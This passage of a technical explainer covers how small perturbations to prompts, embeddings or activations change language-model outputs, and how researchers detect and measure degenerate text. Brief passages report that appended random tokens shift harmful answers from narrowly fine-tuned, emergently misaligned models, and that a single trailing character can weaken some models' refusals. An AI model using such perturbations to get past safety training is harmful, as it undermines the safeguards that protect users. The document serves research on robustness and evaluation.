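where $T(\alpha)$ is the list of next-token probabilities. The same $\delta$ works for prompts of every length. If it were 1%, the theorem would allow 10 changed tokens in a prompt of 1,000, but it would not cover even one change in a prompt of 20.

The reason is easiest to see in a single attention layer, which takes a weighted average over the tokens. Suppose each token's weight, before the model scales the weights to add up to 1, always lies between $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$. If a share $\delta$ of the tokens changes, those tokens receive at most $\delta\, w_{\max}/w_{\min}$ of the total weight, and this bound shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does. The full proof extends this to many layers, where early tokens also influence the vectors of later ones.

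The theorem assumes that the vectors encoding each token's position stay within fixed bounds, as they do in the common rotary method, and that every part of the model is continuous. It doesn't cover reasoning whose length grows with the prompt. It also compares only prompts with the same number of tokens, which excludes most typos and all inserted spaces because they change that number.

In practice, $\delta$ may be tiny. If a token's attention score is 10 points above all the others, its weight is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times each of theirs. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it would still receive 96% of the total attention weight, and changing that token could change the answer.

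To test the theorem, Pasten and colleagues gave models a short instruction and 190 zeros, then changed randomly chosen digits other than the last. They tried 100 variations at each rate of change. With one digit changed, every model still predicted 0 in all 100 cases. With nine changed, all but two of the models still predicted 0 every time. Changes near the end had the largest effect, and those near the beginning had almost none.

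A long row of zeros is an easy case, because 0 remains a sensible guess after one digit changes. In the second test, a single token should change the model's answer. The models had to judge whether a Python function contained a syntax error, given either a correct version or one in which a single wrong token broke the code. Llama 3 8B responded to the error in only 21 of 100 examples, and phi-4 gave the same output for all of them. Ignoring a changed token is useful when the token is a typo, but not when it reverses the correct answer.

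### Tokens added at the end

The theorem doesn't apply to an edit that changes the last token. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) appended one or a few random tokens to eight questions. Their models had received extra training on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

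For each of 200 sampled additions, each tested model generated 30 answers, and another model scored how malicious they were, from 0 to 100. The average spread in scores across the additions ranged from 51.5 points for a Qwen model trained on medical advice to 74.1 for a Gemma model trained on insecure code. Random variation in the sampled answers could produce part of this spread. If single answers had a standard deviation of 40 points, the average score of 30 answers would have a standard error of about 7. The highest and lowest of 200 such averages would then typically lie about 40 points apart, even if the added tokens had no effect. Repeated runs of the unedited questions would show how much of the spread is due to chance.

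The shifts in score were partly predictable, so chance can't explain all of them. Li and colleagues call them only "seemingly unpredictable". The similarity between a question's activations and the harmful training data barely predicted the shifts. Li and colleagues then fitted a direction in the original model's activations to the scores on 822 other prompts. Across three trained models, an edited question's position along that direction correlated with its score at 0.53 to 0.75. The remaining variation includes sampling noise and errors by the judge, whose scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.60.

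Researchers have also found that a single trailing character can weaken the refusals of some models with safety training.

### Tokens the model barely saw in training

A single-token edit can have an unusual effect if the new token is a glitch token, a vocabulary entry that hardly ever appeared in the training text. Glitch tokens arise when developers build the tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became one token in GPT-2's vocabulary. When users asked some later OpenAI models with the same vocabulary to repeat it, the models produced an unrelated word such as "distribute".

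Training leaves recognisable traces on such tokens. If a token never appears in the input, training never adjusts its input embedding to fit any context. The embedding stays near its random starting value, or shrinks if the training method pulls all weights towards zero. In the output matrix, the gradient for token $i$'s row $w_i$ at one training step is

$$\nabla_{w_i} L = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability, $h$ is the final hidden state, and $y_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, $y_i$ is always 0, so every step pushes its row away from $h$. All unused tokens receive similar pushes, and their rows end up pointing in similar directions.

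In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) detected glitch tokens automatically by looking for input embeddings with unusually small norms, or for output rows that resemble those of tokens known to be unused. They then prompted the model to repeat each suspected token. A model can normally copy a token it has learned, so a very low probability for the correct copy confirms that the token is a glitch token.

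The number of glitch tokens depends on how closely the tokenizer's text matched the training text, so a count for one model is little help in estimating another's. An experimenter who draws random replacements from the whole vocabulary, as Chan and colleagues did with GPT-2, will occasionally pick a glitch token. Screening these tokens out first, or reporting their swaps separately, keeps a few untrained embeddings from distorting the average effect of an ordinary swap.

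## Telling a changed text from a degenerate one

A perturbation that changes one token can change every token after it, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. Suppose a model using greedy decoding answers "Are apples red?" with "Many apples are red, though some are green." If "Apples" was nearly tied with "Many" as the first word, a tiny perturbation could change the answer to "Apples come in several colours, including red." The two answers have no word in the same position, yet both are correct and easy to read. The distance between two texts therefore can't show whether either is degenerate.

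Rounding alone can make texts differ this much. Yuan and colleagues also recorded accuracy and answer length when they compared greedy answers across 12 hardware configurations. The table gives the standard deviations across configurations in bfloat16, on 30 competition problems (AIME'24) and 500 mathematics problems (MATH500). The first two models in the table reason at length before answering.

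| Model | AIME'24 accuracy, in points | AIME'24 length, in tokens | MATH500 accuracy, in points | MATH500 length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 9,190 | 1.04 | 2,774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 9,349 | 1.59 | 4,015 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 211 | 0.83 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 119 | 0.94 | 124 |

In float32, the variation in length on AIME'24 fell to zero for all four models. The 9,000 tokens described in the paper's abstract as a difference in length are actually a standard deviation, so the gap between the shortest and longest answers is larger. Part of the contrast between the two kinds of model comes from the length limit, which was 32,768 tokens for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others.

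On MATH500, the first model's answers varied in length by thousands of tokens, while its accuracy varied by about one point. If rounding had made many answers degenerate in some configurations but not in others, accuracy should have varied more. The large accuracy difference on AIME'24 amounts to only about three of the 30 problems. Length alone is not enough to identify a degenerate answer, because an answer that reaches the limit may contain a long argument or an endless loop.

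### Measuring how fast two runs separate

Physicists describe the separation of two nearby runs of a system with the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$. If the runs start a tiny distance $\delta_0$ apart, their distance after $t$ steps is roughly

$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

With an exponent of $\lambda = 0.1$ per step, the distance grows tenfold every 23 steps, and with a negative exponent it shrinks. A system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules, stays within bounds, never settles into a repeating cycle, and has a positive exponent.

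For a language model, the exponent depends on what counts as a step. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) distinguishes three "clocks": the layers within one pass, the progress of training, and the generation of text. Only an exponent measured over text generation describes how two answers drift apart as the model writes them.

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added random noise to the prompt embeddings of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, let it generate text as usual with greedy decoding, and compared the last-layer vectors of the original and perturbed runs. In about 90% of pairs, both runs produced the same tokens at first, and the distance between their vectors sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the distance jumped to its maximum within a few steps.

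Such a jump doesn't fit an exponential curve, so the researchers could not estimate the exponent reliably. They propose counting the tokens until the first difference instead. They interpret the jumps as a sign of chaos, but any system with a sharp boundary between two outcomes can separate nearby runs this way without being chaotic.

Rounding probably also contributed to the disturbance, since the model ran in float16. The smallest noise vector had length 0.00025. Spread evenly over the 1,536 entries of one embedding, it adds about 0.0000064 to each, less than the gap between adjacent float16 values near 0.01. Spread over a 50-token prompt, it adds about 0.0000009 per entry, and float16 would round most of that away.

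Jaca and colleagues also tested how the noise reaches later tokens by limiting attention to a window of recent tokens. With windows of intermediate size, the two runs never separated, because the first new tokens were identical in both runs and, once they filled the window, the model could no longer attend to the perturbed prompt. With large windows, the runs separated again after a delay.

The perturbed texts stayed on topic, but the researchers had chosen the noise size for that purpose, so this isn't a finding. The texts do show that outputs can diverge completely without becoming incoherent, as did the earlier noise experiment, in which a chain of reasoning stayed coherent.

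Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, measured how a change to a vector grows across layers. They changed one entry of a vector inside a Qwen model while it processed "Cats are animals", then checked whether each entry of a later layer's output moved by more or less than the original change. Most entries moved by less than that change in shallow layers and by more in deep ones. But counting entries can mislead. If all 5,120 entries move by 2% of the original change, each counts as convergent, although the whole vector has moved by $0.02 \times \sqrt{5120} \approx 1.43$ times that change.

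They also define an exponent for generated text but don't measure it. Their evidence from model answers comes from setting the smallest 5% of activations in every layer to zero, which lowered accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions by more than 20%. Because this intervention changes activations at every layer, it doesn't test sensitivity to a small change made only at the start.

### When the model reads a mixture of tokens

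A different group of experiments never picks a token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, feeds the model the average embedding of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

$$F(x) = \sum_i p_i(x)\, e_i$$

In the earlier example, the next input would be a mixture of the embeddings of "Yes" (70.5%), "No" (26%) and "It" (3.5%). The prompt stays fixed, and each new mixture replaces the previous one at the same position, so the context never grows. Jones notes that ordinary generation is a different system.

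The exponent has a clear meaning here because the fed-back vector can change by any amount. Jones found positive exponents in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. He mapped how Qwen2.5-0.5B behaved at many combinations of temperature and steering strength (steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour). In one map, about 30% of the combinations were chaotic and about two thirds settled into repeating text, such as the two-word loop "is it" in one region.

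Changing only how the computer grouped its requests altered the text in 173 of 192 chaotic runs but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones. The most reproducible outputs were the ones a reader would call degenerate. Text can therefore be degenerate when the exponent is negative and coherent when it is positive.

| Study | What the model reads next | What a step is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaca and colleagues | The chosen token | One generated token | Sudden separation, no reliable exponent |
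| Li and colleagues | Nothing, since there is one pass | One layer | Growth mainly in deep layers |
| Jones | A weighted mixture of embeddings | One round of feedback | Positive and negative exponents |

### Four kinds of detector

Repetition is the easiest fault to count. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ neighbouring words or tokens, and the distinct-n score is

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different n-grams}}{\text{total number of n-grams}}$$

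A score near 1 means almost nothing repeats. Longer texts have lower scores because common phrases recur, so the comparison text should be the same length. Some good answers, such as song lyrics and multiplication tables, are also repetitive.

Length is another simple signal. Very short outputs may be empty replies, and outputs that reach the limit may be loops.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For an output $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to the prompt $x$,

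$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln \Pr(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

The experimenter calculates the text's average log-probability per token with the unperturbed model, because the perturbed model may assign high probability to its own nonsense. Scrambled tokens get a low average. If each token is drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the average can't be higher than −11.5, whichever model scores the text.

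A second language model can also classify the texts. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V3 to label each text as coherent or gibberish, with instructions to ignore truth, helpfulness and style. A changed text that is false or unhelpful but still makes sense should therefore be labelled coherent.

### A filter that misses a loop

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, combined three of these signals in a steering experiment. They discarded an output if any of these conditions held:

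- It had fewer than five tokens.
- One token occurred more than 15 times in a row.
- Its mean log-probability under the unsteered model was below −5, which corresponds to a perplexity above 148.

At layer 20, the filter removed about 24% of the outputs. The next table shows the filter applied to five invented texts, assuming one token per word.

| Text | Distinct word pairs | Longest run of one word | Mean log-probability | Filter |
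|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary answer of 40 words | 38 of 39 | 1 | −1.5 | keeps it |
| "The cat" 20 times | 2 of 39 | 1 | −0.9 | keeps it |
| "red" 40 times | 1 of 39 | 40 | −0.5 | discards it |
| 40 random words | 39 of 39 | 1 | −12 | discards it |
| "Yes" | none | 1 | −0.35 | discards it |

"The cat" repeated 20 times passes all three rules. It has 40 words, and no word follows itself. The first four words may be hard to predict, with an average log-probability of −8, but the rest follow an obvious pattern. If those 36 words average −0.1, the mean for the whole text is −0.89, far above the limit. Yet the text contains only two different word pairs, "The cat" and "cat The", so its distinct-2 score is 0.05.

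The filter also makes the opposite mistake with "Yes", which is a good answer to "Are apples red?". Any length rule has to account for the question.

A more general loop test compares each token with the one $k$ places earlier:

$$r_k = \frac{\text{number of positions } t \text{ with } y_t = y_{t-k}}{N-k}$$

For "The cat", $r_2$ is 1, because every word matches the word two places before it. In ordinary prose, the score is low for every $k$. Testing all values of $k$ up to about 50 would also detect repeated sentences, although small variations in a loop could lower the score.

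If an answer has 900 good tokens followed by 100 tokens of "The cat" repeated, the loop changes the score for the whole answer only slightly. Scoring each successive window of 100 tokens reveals the loop and roughly where it starts.

The same failure occurs in real experiments. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered small Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. At some settings, standard detectors for loops and length flagged no outputs as degenerate, although word variety had fallen to a third of its normal level. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added a score that compares word variety with that of unsteered answers to the same prompts, then rechecked all their earlier results. A style change they had reported in Qwen turned out to be only partly free of degeneration, while a similar one in Gemma held up.

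Lowering the perplexity limit wouldn't solve the problem, because loops are predictable and predictable text has low perplexity. In *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026), a rule discarded steered text whose perplexity was more than ten times normal, but one set of outputs whose main fault was repetition scored only 1.15 times normal. An independent Llama model gave almost the same figure, 1.13, so the low score wasn't simply due to the steered model assigning high probability to its own text.

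Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that text with a genuinely new style tended to be less probable under the unsteered model. A strict rule that keeps only probable text could therefore discard such changes and keep repetitive loops.

### Classes of degenerate text

Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, produced a large collection of faulty text for an art installation. Llama-3.2-3B wrote an endless sea story based on Joseph Conrad's *Typhoon*, with its own recent passages as context. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, assessed about 144,000 passages one at a time. It first classified each passage as degenerate or not, then named the fault, and could withdraw the first classification. The last column compares the paper's classes with the three outcomes used here.

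| Class | Faults | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative drift | New characters, or a setting outside the story | Changed but coherent |
| Incoherence | Repeated words, repeated phrases, garbled language | Degenerate |
| Assistant behaviour | Comments on the text, apologies, refusals, speaking as the model | Changed but coherent |

This paper therefore uses "degenerate" much more broadly. In one drifting passage, the chief mate walks through deep snow, which is wrong for a ship in the China seas but still readable. In the main runs, the judge flagged 50% of passages without any steering, 44% when instructions alone set the mood, and 58% and 65% under the two steering methods. Flagged passages can be readable, so only the incoherence rate comes close to measuring how much of the output was unreadable. That rate rose most under the simpler of the two steering methods.

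Faults also tended to persist once they appeared. Unsteered continuations were clean 82% of the time when the ten preceding passages were all clean, but only 28% of the time when all ten were degenerate. Other differences between the contexts could explain some of this gap, but it suggests that an output's label depends on how long the model writes. A perturbation may look harmless over 50 tokens but harmful over 5,000.

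### How often judges are wrong

A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, checked samples from each class that had already passed some automatic tests. It rejected 62 of 500 passages labelled incoherent (12%) and 140 of 501 labelled clean (28%). Two capable judges can therefore disagree about a substantial share of passages, but these percentages aren't error rates for the whole collection, because the researchers selected the samples and the second judge followed a strict rule for clean text. A final check by hand removed another 49 passages.

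Wei and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the model's internal vectors. When their examples of good text came only from the language model, the classifier labelled 70% of Conrad's own prose as degenerate. It had evidently learned to recognise the model's usual style rather than coherence. Adding Conrad's paragraphs to the good examples corrected this. A classifier trained only on a model's normal answers might mistake any unusual answer for a broken one.

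The judge's instructions affect the result too. For this story, the prompt had to list violent scenes, old-fashioned language and repeated mentions of waves as acceptable. Another judge, using a separate coherence scale from 1 to 5, gave Conrad's real passages an average of 4.91, a check that it could recognise good text in an unusual style.

### What can look like an effect of the perturbation

Loops may come from the decoding method. Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019 that always choosing highly probable text tends to produce bland, repetitive output, and they introduced top-p sampling as a remedy. Greedy decoding, which perturbation experiments often use, can therefore cause more loops in both the original and the perturbed runs. A penalty on repeated tokens, such as the one in the *Typhoon* project, makes loops less likely, but it also lowers the probability of names and common words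 that have to be repeated, which could contribute to misspelt names.

Models produce degenerate text even without a perturbation. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports degenerate text in 6.8% of outputs from models given no specific topic. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. If an experimenter perturbs a Qwen model under similar conditions and finds loops in 10% of 200 outputs, that result is not evidence that the perturbation had an effect.

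A fluent answer to the wrong question needs a separate label. "No, ripe bananas are usually yellow" should pass every test for coherence, even if the question was about apples. The experimenter can ask one judge whether the text is coherent, without showing it the prompt, and ask another whether the text answers the prompt. A single score for both would make it hard to tell a misunderstood prompt from incoherent output.

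Keyword scorers cause a different error by counting nonsense as compliance. Many researchers test whether a model refuses harmful requests by searching its output for phrases such as "I cannot", which a string of nonsense doesn't contain. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that automated safety classifiers can similarly mistake repeated phrases and empty formatting for successful steering. The paper on SmoothLLM, a defence that changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, discusses the problem as an "incoherency threshold".

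Keyword scorers can also fail on readable text. The one Khan and colleagues used detected only 57.5% of refusals and often missed the polite ones. A loop of "I can't answer that", on the other hand, counts as a refusal even though the text is degenerate.

Removing degenerate outputs before scoring also biases the results if the researcher doesn't report how many were removed. Suppose 24 of 100 outputs are degenerate and 38 of the other 76 are refusals. The refusal rate is 50% among the readable outputs but 38% among all of them. If the share of degenerate text changes with the size of the perturbation, one rate can rise while the other falls.

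Degenerate text can look like a new behaviour. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen increased the strength of one steering direction, a behaviour became more common and then rarer. It became rarer because the text was degenerating, although the decline looked like a switch to another style.

### A labelling protocol

The experimenter can avoid most of these errors by deciding how to label the texts before looking at the perturbed ones:

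1. Write down the three outcomes, with examples of difficult cases. These should include one-word answers, refusals, answers in another language, and texts that stop at the length limit.
2. Generate unperturbed outputs with the same prompts, length limit, number format and decoding settings. Use several samples per prompt, or several hardware configurations if decoding is greedy.
3. Set the limits for repetition, length and perplexity on a separate batch of these control outputs. For example, the repetition limit could be the distinct-2 score that 99% of control texts of similar length exceed.
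4. Apply the automatic detectors and the judge to all outputs, with the perturbed and unperturbed texts mixed together. Keep each detector's result as well as the final label.
5. Have at least two people read a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged outputs, without knowing which runs were perturbed. Report how often they agree.
6. Report the share of each outcome among all outputs, including those that a filter would discard.

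The human sample also makes it possible to correct the automatic count. Suppose the detectors flag 120 of 1,000 outputs. People read 60 of the flagged outputs and find that 48, or 80%, are degenerate. They then read 100 of the 880 unflagged outputs and find 3 more. The estimated total is

$$0.80 \times 120 + 0.03 \times 880 \approx 122$$

The corrected total is close to the original count only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Its standard error is about 16 outputs, mostly because the sample of outputs that no detector flagged is small. Reading more of these outputs would therefore improve the estimate most, and readers would also find loops like "The cat" among them.

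## Mapping where the output breaks down

A detector labels one text at a time, so it takes many runs to find where breakdown begins. The experimenter perturbs the same prompt by different amounts, labels each output, and measures how the share of degenerate outputs changes with the size of the perturbation.

### From a coarse sweep to a probability curve

The simplest map covers one prompt and one direction. If $x$ is the original embedding and $v$ a direction of length 1, the experimenter feeds in $x + sv$ and varies the size $s$:

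1. Test a few widely spaced sizes, such as 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, to find one with a coherent output and a larger one with a degenerate output.
2. Test evenly spaced sizes over the whole range to check that the output breaks down only once along the path.
3. Narrow the interval by bisection, which tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the change.
4. Generate many outputs at each of several sizes around the result.
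5. Fit a curve for the probability of a degenerate output.

Suppose the output is coherent at a size of 2 and degenerate at 4. Bisection might then go as follows:

| Size tested | Output | Remaining interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | coherent | 3 to 4 | 1 |
| 3.5 | degenerate | 3 to 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 3.25 | degenerate | 3 to 3.25 | 0.25 |
| 3.125 | coherent | 3.125 to 3.25 | 0.125 |
| 3.1875 | coherent | 3.1875 to 3.25 | 0.0625 |

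Five halvings reduce the width from 2 to $2/2^5 = 0.0625$. An evenly spaced sweep would need 31 runs for the same precision.

Bisection can silently miss a breakdown if the output breaks down in more than one range of sizes. Suppose the output is also degenerate between 2.2 and 2.6 and then recovers. The output at 3 is still coherent, so the search moves upwards and misses the lower band. The evenly spaced sizes in step 2 guard against this, although they can miss a band narrower than their spacing.

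Bisection also never goes back on a decision. If the model samples its tokens and happens to produce one degenerate text at size 3, the search continues between 2 and 3 and can't return to 3.2. Near the boundary, the experimenter therefore needs repeated samples and a curve such as

$$P(s) = b + \frac{1-b}{1 + e^{-(s - s_{50})/w}}$$

Here $b$ is the share of degenerate outputs without any perturbation, $s_{50}$ is the size at which the perturbation breaks half of the outputs that would otherwise have been coherent, and $w$ sets the width of the transition. If $b$ is zero, the probability rises from 10% to 90% over a distance of about $4.4w$. With $s_{50} = 3.2$ and $w = 0.1$, the curve gives these values:

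| Size | Probability of a degenerate output | Expected number in 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 2% | 0 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 2 |
| 3.2 | 50% | 10 |
| 3.4 | 88% | 18 |
| 3.6 | 98% | 20 |

Twenty samples give only a rough estimate at any one size. If the true probability of degenerate text is 50%, a count anywhere from 6 to 14 would be unsurprising. The fitted curve is more precise because it uses the samples from all sizes.

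The length limit has to stay the same across all measurements. If every token has a 0.1% chance of starting a loop that never ends, about 5% of texts are looping after 50 tokens and 63% after 1,000. The same perturbation would therefore fall well below $s_{50}$ with a 50-token limit and above it with a 1,000-token limit.

### What random directions can rule out

A map along one direction doesn't describe the others, so the experimenter may repeat the test at a fixed size with many random directions. Suppose 100 directions are tested and none produces a degenerate output. If a share $f$ of all directions produced one, the chance of this result would be $(1-f)^{100}$, which is about 5% at $f = 0.03$. The test therefore shows with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of directions fail at that size.

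This bound doesn't apply to the worst direction. In 4,096 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in ten billion lies within 84 degrees of a given direction. Even if the output broke down everywhere within that angle, 100 random tests would almost certainly miss it.

### Asking GPT-J to define vectors that match no word

In *Mapping the semantic void*, the independent researcher mwatkins (2023) mapped the embedding space of GPT-J, an open model with 50,257 tokens and 4,096-dimensional embeddings. He placed a vector that matched no token into the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is" and let the model complete it. He drew 100 vectors in random directions at each of 112 distances from the centroid, the average of all the token embeddings. The distances ranged from 0.018 to about 22,000.

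Almost all token embeddings are about 1 from the centroid and about 2 from the origin. In high dimensions, any normally distributed cloud of points looks like a thin shell from any point. Commenters pointed this out after the post described the region as a special zone where two spherical shells intersect, and mwatkins added a note accepting the correction. The other distances he reports fit this simpler explanation. The centroid is 1.718 from the origin, and $\sqrt{1.718^2 + 1^2} \approx 2$, as expected if tokens scatter in all directions around the centroid. Two random tokens should then be about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, apart, and he measured an average of 1.419.

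A random vector at distance 1 is therefore as far from the centroid as a real token, but it is also about 1.4 from nearly every token. The definitions changed with distance in a regular way:

| Distance from the centroid | Typical definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | A person who is not a member of a group |
| 0.5 to 1 | Members of groups, and near 1 also authority, states of being and the ability to do something |
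| 2 to 200 | Small, round, flat or sharp things, holes, animals, plants and materials, with the greatest variety at 5 to 10 |
| Above 500 | Members of a group united by some common characteristic |

Most of these outputs count as changed but coherent. Even at a distance of 10,000, where the vector is thousands of times longer than any token embedding, GPT-J usually wrote a grammatical definition. But very different vectors got nearly the same text, so the definition was no longer connected to the vector. A detector that reads one output at a time can't detect this. The experimenter would have to compare outputs across inputs and count the distinct answers.

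### Paths out from the centroid

The sequel, *Mapping the semantic void II*, follows a straight line from the centroid through each of ten whole-word tokens and beyond, using greedy decoding. The table summarises the path through " broccoli". The angles are calculated from the distances above, assuming the path starts at a right angle to the line from the origin to the centroid.

| Distance from the centroid | Angle between the vector and the centroid | Definition |
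|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | 0° to 7° | A person outside a group |
| 0.512 to 0.5256 | 17° | A member of the British royal family |
| 0.59 to 0.69 | 19° to 22° | A member of the cabbage family |
| 0.90 to 1.00 (includes the token) | 28° to 30° | A vegetable with a green head and a stalk |
| 5.9 to 94 | 74° to 89° | A vegetable with a large head and a stalk |
| 128.5 to 145.40 | 89.2° to 89.3° | A small, green, edible vegetable |
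| 145.44 to 173 | 89.3° to 89.4° | A member of a group with common attitudes |
| 400 to 1,000 | 89.8° to 89.9° | A member of a group with a common characteristic |

Some of these switches happen within very narrow ranges. The output changes from the royal family to a garden vegetable between 0.5256 and 0.5258, and from the vegetable to a group between 145.40 and 145.44. Because these are greedy outputs, the figures show where tokens tie, but not how fast their probabilities change.

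The paths also show that a search should check for more than one change, because the output can return to an earlier definition. GPT-J defined " London" as a city at distances from 0.68 to 0.97, as a person from London from 7 to 13, and as a city again from 19 to 165, in the same words as the first definition.

The sequel also follows the straight line between each pair of the ten tokens in ten steps. The definition usually switched about halfway. On the way from " radio" to " laundry", it changed from broadcasting to a place where people buy or sell things, and then to a place where clothes are washed. Some paths passed through a generic definition. Between " purple" and " radio", for example, it was a person outside a group. This may be because the midpoint of such a line is only about 0.7 from the centroid, closer to the region where generic definitions dominate.

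### Does normalisation explain the pattern?

Several readers objected that GPT-J normalises a vector before using it. Vectors very close to the centroid or very far from it could then produce vague definitions simply because they are unlike any the model normally receives.

In reply, mwatkins pointed to a prompt with no artificial vector. When he asked GPT-J to define an empty pair of quotation marks, it answered that the word meant a person who is a member of a group. His 2024 follow-up, *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, adds that the base version of GPT-4 defined the empty string as a person who is not a member of the clergy. He concludes from these results that normalisation cannot play a central role.

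That conclusion is too strong. The empty string shows what a model writes when there is no word to define, but normalisation could still determine the distances at which a vector stops working as a word and the model falls back on that default answer.

The angles in the broccoli table support this near the centroid. At a distance of 0.1, every vector points within about 3 degrees of the centroid, so after normalisation the first layer receives almost the same input whatever the random direction. That would explain why the definitions are similar.

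Far from the centroid, a change in direction can't explain the change in output. Between distances of 145 and 1,000, the vector turns by only about 0.6 degrees, yet the vegetable disappears from the output. The vector's length changes a great deal, though, and normalisation doesn't remove every effect of length. If a layer adds a vector of length 10 at a right angle, it turns a stream vector of length 20 by 27 degrees but one of length 1,000 by only 0.6 degrees. The later layers would then receive something close to the raw embedding, although training has adapted them to vectors that earlier layers have already processed. This explanation is plausible but needs a test, such as measuring how much the vector at that position turns between the first layer and the last.

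### How a word's meaning fades under random displacement

In the first post, mwatkins also moved " hatred" step by step along a fixed direction. At first the model still defined it as a strong feeling of dislike or hostility. Then the definition became circular ("a feeling of hatred or hatred of someone or something"), and later it described a person outside a particular group. Random directions had the same effect.

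A later experiment measured this for ten words by adding random vectors, 100 at each of seven lengths from 0.1 to 4.6. Traces of the original definition remained even at 4.6, more than three times the usual distance between two tokens. When the experimenter rescaled each perturbed vector to the original token's distance from the centroid, almost all traces disappeared once the vector was more than 1 away from the token.

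It might seem from this that meaning survives movement away from the centroid but not movement around it. But the rescaling also shrinks the part of the vector that belongs to the word. If the word's own part has length 1 and the noise has length $r$ at a right angle to it, rescaling leaves the word with

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

of its original part. At $r = 1.6$ this is 0.53, and the rescaled vector is about 0.96 from the token. On the path from the centroid to " broccoli", the definition became generic just below a distance of 0.53, without any noise at all. The faster fading may therefore come mostly from a weaker word signal.

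### How much comes from the prompt and the decoding

The wording of the prompt changed the results most near the centroid. With "According to the dictionary, '…' means", about 90% of the definitions at a distance of 0.1 were "to be" or "to become", and definitions about a person outside a group no longer appeared. At larger distances, the different prompts produced similar themes. Asking for a definition also makes sentences that begin with "a person who" or "a small" more likely, so some of the themes may reflect how dictionaries are written more than the embedding space.

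Greedy decoding can add oddly specific details. Once the model has written "a person who is not a member of the", the next word has to name something people belong to, and "Church" is a likely choice. "Church of" then leaves few common endings. When GPT-4 base continued such a sentence after "Church" at a temperature of 0.5, more than 30% of its answers named the Mormon church and almost all the others the Church of England. The Mormon church appeared only when the prompt put the empty string in double quotation marks rather than single ones.

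A commenter on *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* guessed that the answers about membership come from computer code, where an empty pair of quotation marks can stand for all elements of a set or for none. The commenter had no explanation for the small round things.

The follow-up repeated the experiment on fifteen other models from the GPT-2, Pythia, OpenLLaMA, Mistral and StableLM families, with 50 random vectors at each distance. Group membership was the most common theme across the models, and eight of the sixteen, counting GPT-J, produced the same sentence about a person outside the Mormon church. The theme was widespread up to a distance of 100 in two of the Pythia models, 500 in the largest Pythia model, and 10,000 in the OpenLLaMA models.

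The repeat shows that the pattern extends beyond GPT-J, but the sixteen models aren't independent cases. GPT-J and the Pythia models were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile, and all sixteen were given the same kind of prompt.

### Breakdown under steering

Several experiments from 2026 tested how far a model can be steered before its text degenerates. Steering perturbs the inner layers, usually at many positions and again for every new token, whereas a changed input embedding enters only once, through the prompt. The perturbation sizes from these experiments therefore don't apply to input embeddings, but the same methods can be used to study them.

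McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated subject. A judge model scored how well each response answered the question, from 0 to 100. Unsteered responses averaged about 90. For each steering direction, the researchers looked for the strength at which the average score fell to 30.

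Because the scores varied a lot between answers, they used probabilistic bisection. The method starts with a probability distribution for where the threshold lies and always tests at its median $m$. If the test suggests that the threshold is higher, and such tests are right with probability $q$, the new distribution is

$$f_{\text{new}}(s) = \begin{cases} 2q\, f(s) & \text{if } s > m \\ 2(1-q)\, f(s) & \text{if } s < m \end{cases}$$

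In the earlier example, suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 4. If $q = 0.7$ and the output at 3 is coherent, the interval above 3 gets 70% of the probability and the next test is at 3.29. The interval below 3 keeps 30%, so the search can return there if the first result was misleading.

The scores had two peaks, with most answers either largely on topic or completely derailed, so few answers may score anywhere near an average of 30. For example, the average would be 30 if one third of the answers scored 90 and two thirds scored 0. Fluent text about the wrong subject also gets a low score, so a score below the threshold doesn't necessarily mean that the output stopped making sense.

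Thresholds differed so much between directions that a single shared strength produced gibberish for some and had too little effect for others. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupted itself and restarted its answer. This happened in 7.4% of answers when each direction had its own strength, but in at most 2.7% in a sweep with shared strengths.

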